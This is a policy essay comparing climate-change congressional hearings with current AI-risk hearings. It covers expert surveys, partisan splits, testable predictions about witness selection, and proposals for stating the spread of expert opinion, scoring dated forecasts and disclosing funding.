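In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises people worried about AI to make allies in both parties and to keep trying even after a partisan split appears. He also advises them to avoid badly designed bills and their allies' unrelated causes, and to state their uncertainty in numbers. He admits that it is risky to learn too much from one movement. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* calls the flaws in his full report critical and says an academic conference should have rejected it.

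His claim that Congress invited similar numbers of mainstream scientists and sceptics after 1994 is also shaky. McCright and Dunlap's count does show similar numbers, but it includes only six testimonies by sceptics from that period.

If Baum is right, what matters is who pays the witnesses and whether they start to appear when profits are at stake. If Heninger is right, it matters more which members invite the researchers who warn about AI. If only one party invites those researchers, their movement could have a problem even if no company ever pays a sceptic.

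### What carries over and what does not

Hearings on AI risk work in much the same way as climate hearings. The majority party still picks most of the panel, the House forms still don't cover private American funding, and members still can't check technical claims for themselves. Some companies also stand to lose a lot from regulation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has accused people who express worries about AI of having a "God complex", according to the newspaper The National. The main differences are in the state of expert opinion and in what the companies say.

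**Experts disagree far more about AI than about climate change.** In the newest large survey by AI Impacts, researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When the survey team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, including 26% who put it at 25% or more. The team collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited nearly 20,000 researchers, about a tenth of whom replied, and it thinks people at the leading AI companies are under-represented.

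The median in the 2023 survey was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Smaller polls show the same spread. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.

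A witness can also mislead a committee by quoting a finding without defining its terms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a committee that wasn't told this could think the experts expected mass death.

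No finding about AI catastrophe is comparable to the attribution of warming to human activity, which scientists could check against decades of measurements. A witness who denied a human cause in 2010 was contradicting that evidence, whereas a witness who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% is disagreeing with many researchers. Pairing that witness with one who puts the risk at 30% is therefore not false balance, but presenting "the risk is negligible" and "the risk is worth taking seriously" as equally common views would be, if surveys show that they aren't.

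Researchers may agree more about what to do than about the odds. In another recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

**Some developers warn about their own products.** Several AI executives have made their fears public, whereas the Global Climate Coalition kept promoting doubt after its advisers had told it privately that the contrarians were wrong. Baum listed Mark Zuckerberg, head of the company that became Meta, among the corporate sceptics of 2018. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

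**Many sceptics are not paid by industry.** Baum thought most of the sceptics he surveyed had no ties to industry, and that this could make them more persuasive. Exceptions include Yann LeCun, probably the best-known sceptic, who was Meta's chief AI scientist. A committee that assumed every dismissive witness was speaking for a company would often be wrong, as it would probably have been about Christy.

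**Both parties are split on AI.** In September 2026, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson warned against emergency legislation, while Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Some Democrats wanted tougher safety reviews, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, wanted to ban superintelligence. This looks more like climate politics in the 1980s than in 2009, but it may not last. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a post for people in the field, warns that AI safety is already starting to look left-wing.

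**Critics treat the people who warn about AI as the interested party.** Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and got a 70-year monopoly. He was suggesting regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the academic James O'Sullivan argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work". If they are right, an Anthropic executive who warns a committee about catastrophe has a motive much like that of an oil executive who denied warming. Baum also foresaw this, writing that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their love of nature.

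The possibility of regulatory capture is a good reason to read a bill closely, especially if it contains licensing rules that only the largest companies could afford to meet. But it is a poor argument about the risk, because Anthropic's motives are no more evidence of whether its models are dangerous than AT&T's were of whether telephones were. Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown scholar who has studied antitrust policy for decades, told The National that the comparison with AT&T was not quite accurate. He wants mandatory safety testing but thinks vague agreements to slow down might do more harm than good.

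**Congress may have less time to respond to AI.** The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has said that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not have decades for AI, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, a ten-year delay would do far more harm with AI than it did with climate. Congress would also have less chance to find out which witnesses had been right about AI, as researchers eventually did for Michaels and Hansen on climate.

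### Four predictions that could fail

The climate record is useful for AI only if it yields predictions that could be wrong. Researchers can check the predictions below by coding witness lists, transcripts and floor speeches from the Congress that starts in January 2027.

| Prediction | Basis in the climate record | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party control predicts the share of dismissive witnesses | Outright denial made up 7.9% of scientists' stated views on the cause under Republicans and 1.1% under Democrats | One party invites most of the dismissive witnesses | Both parties invite them about equally |
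| Dismissive testimony clusters where a bill is live | Contrarians were over-represented at the hearings that mattered most to cap-and-trade | More dismissive witnesses per hearing in committees considering an AI safety bill | The same rate or less than at other AI hearings |
| Opponents move from "the risk is not real" to cost and China | Cost was the most common contrarian claim in floor speeches, and complaints about other countries lasted for decades | Opponents talk mainly about cost and China | Denial of the risk becomes the main objection |
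| Members quote dismissive witnesses to justify votes already decided | Hagel quoted the oil industry's cost estimates in support of his own resolution | Members who quote them had opposed the bill before the hearing | Several change position only after the testimony |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026, when Republicans ran both chambers, is against the simplest prediction about party control, that Republican chairs will seat dismissive witnesses. Two Republicans, John Moolenaar and Hawley, chaired hearings on AI risk. Beall (2025) warned of "existential risk" from superintelligence at Moolenaar's hearing in June 2025, and none of the five witnesses at Hawley's September 2026 hearing on rogue agents was dismissive. Omaar, one of the two loosely dismissive witnesses, submitted her statement to a forum that a Democrat had organised.

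A weaker version of this prediction could still prove right. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and Republicans may be more inclined to invite dismissive witnesses when they are in the minority and have a Democratic bill to oppose. A new select committee on AI could also put most of the important panels under a single chair, though some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

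If fewer than about ten dismissive witnesses testify in two years, the sample will be too small to test this prediction properly. That result would still be informative, because it would mean the pairing familiar from climate hearings had not appeared.

**Live bills.** This prediction has hardly been tested. The most important AI proposal before Congress in 2025 would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. That September a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled *AI at a Crossroads*, with the subtitle "a nationwide strategy or Californication" (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). Members can argue about which government should write the rules without anyone disputing that AI is dangerous.

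The bills of 2027 threaten the companies much more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and SAFE would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. If no dismissive witnesses appear at hearings on these bills, the prediction will have failed under conditions that favoured it. Their appearance wouldn't show that companies sent them, though, because a committee considering a costly bill has its own good reasons to hear from opponents.

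The AI industry already has witnesses on congressional panels. Those at a House cybersecurity hearing in June 2026 included a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

**Cost and China.** The evidence so far supports this prediction best, though only in part. Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Senators from both parties raised China at Hawley's hearing. In June 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP scheduled another hearing, titled *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*.

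The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. Montgomery's models left out the benefits of avoiding warming, so members should ask whether this one subtracts the cost of any accidents that the state laws might have prevented. The group's president, Matt Schruers, does not deny the danger. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, he, a Republican state legislator from Utah and a privacy advocate all agreed that AI needs more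 oversight.

But the prediction is that opponents move from denying the risk to other objections, and there is little sign that industry ever mainly denied AI risk to Congress. There was some early denial, and the bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists a news story headlined "IBM is telling Congress not to fear the rise of an AI 'overlord'". Denial has not disappeared either. President Trump called the warnings part of a "hoax" in September 2026. Cost and China are the main objections in Congress now, but they may have been the main objections from the start.

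**Quoting witnesses.** There has been no floor vote on AI safety in which a member could cite a dismissive witness. But the habit of choosing a position and then calling the experts is not confined to opponents of regulation, and the clearest recent example comes from the side that fears catastrophe. Sanders announced that he would introduce a ban on superintelligence, then hosted Hinton and others at a private briefing, and later cited Hinton when he argued for action. In December he told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say AI cannot be controlled, according to the Associated Press. He may well have formed his view by listening to them earlier.

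Members of Congress can also dismiss a warning without help from a contrarian witness. After leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat on one committee as saying, "I think he's wrong." The member added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but supported a select committee on AI.

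### Two against two when experts split 80–20

Suppose a committee is considering a bill to license advanced AI models. A good survey shows that 80% of specialists think the risk of catastrophe is serious enough to justify a law, while 20% think it is negligible. (These numbers are invented, and no real survey has asked exactly this.) The parties agree on four witnesses, two from each camp.

If the committee drew four specialists at random, it would get an even split about 15% of the time and a panel with one sceptic or none about 82% of the time. A member who took the real panel for a fair sample would think sceptics were two and a half times as common as they are. A member who knew that each side had chosen two witnesses would learn nothing from the panel about the spread of opinion, since it would look the same whether specialists had split 99–1 or 50–50.

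A **statement of the spread** would fix this. Before the witnesses spoke, a nonpartisan official would read out the survey question, the full range of answers, who received the survey and how many replied. If only a tenth of the specialists had replied, as in the AI Impacts survey, the 80% who favour a law would be 8% of everyone invited, and the true share of those invited who favour one could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but members should know that the 80% is an estimate. They should also be told how large respondents think the risk is, because a researcher who puts it at 2% and one who puts it at 60% could both want a law.

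The parties would soon fight over which survey to read. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median among researchers in 2023. People who attend such events are not typical, and a party that could choose the survey would gain much the same advantage as it does from choosing witnesses. An office that neither party controls should choose the survey.

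**Dated forecasts** would give members something to check later. Each witness would estimate the chance of the same events by the same date. Kokotajlo has already given senators one such forecast, a 50% chance that companies will automate all AI research by the end of 2028. Suppose a dismissive witness says 5%. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Kokotajlo would score 0.25 either way, while the dismissive witness would score about 0.90 if companies automate the research by then and 0.0025 if they don't.

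A forecast of 50% gets the same score whatever happens, so a committee could not judge Kokotajlo on this one alone. It would need perhaps ten forecasts from each witness, including some the witness was more confident in, and someone to decide whether the research had been automated. Witnesses should also state their assumptions, as Hansen did with his three emissions scenarios, because the committee can't fairly score a forecast that assumes no new law if Congress then passes one. The forecasts have to be about events smaller and earlier than extinction, because no one could score a forecast of extinction that came true.

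The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* offers a template for these panels. It includes both experts and people with strong forecasting records, and publishes the reasons on each side. Some of its forecasters thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that governments would soon restrict AI models. Others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action. A member could ask a witness about either argument.

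**Full funding disclosure** would show which witnesses have money at stake. On a panel of four, for example, one witness who fears catastrophe might work for a nonprofit whose main donor shares that fear, and the other might own shares in an AI company. One sceptic might be a professor with no outside funding, and the other might work at a think tank that takes money from a chipmaker. If all the money is private and American, current House forms would reveal none of it. Fuller forms would show members that both camps include interested witnesses and that only the professor has no obvious stake. The professor could still be wrong, but members would find it harder to dismiss the professor as an industry witness or to treat the shareholder as a neutral expert.

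Stating the spread is probably the most useful of the three, since experiments found that plainly stating the weight of evidence can undo much of the damage from false balance. The panel could then keep two witnesses on each side if the parties insisted.

### When the majority may be wrong

A committee would be wrong to avoid false balance by refusing to hear the 20%, and more so on AI than on climate, because majority opinion on AI has been changing quickly. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted that some people ignored the risks of superintelligence or considered them science fiction. A chair who had excluded anything that sounded like science fiction at the time would have kept out the people whom Congress now invites.

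Researchers have also revised their forecasts a lot. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. But when researchers were asked when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date was 2098. Opinions that depend this much on a question's wording are a weak basis for excluding any witness.

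Sceptics who are wrong about the risk can also be right about a bill. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will shape so much of what people read. A licensing law could increase that danger by leaving AI to a few large companies. Members should hear this argument before they vote, even if they accept all of Kokotajlo's testimony.

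The majority may also underestimate the risk. A chair who gives one seat to someone who thinks the risk is negligible should consider giving another to someone like the Chalmers professors, who think it is far higher than most of their colleagues do. Climate committees rarely invited such witnesses.

One dissenter on a panel of four or five does a committee little harm, provided that members know how common the dissenter's view is. Using the disagreement as a reason to wait would do more harm, and possibly a great deal if Bengio is right about the time available. But members can hear dissent and still act before it ends, as the House did when it passed the Waxman–Markey bill.
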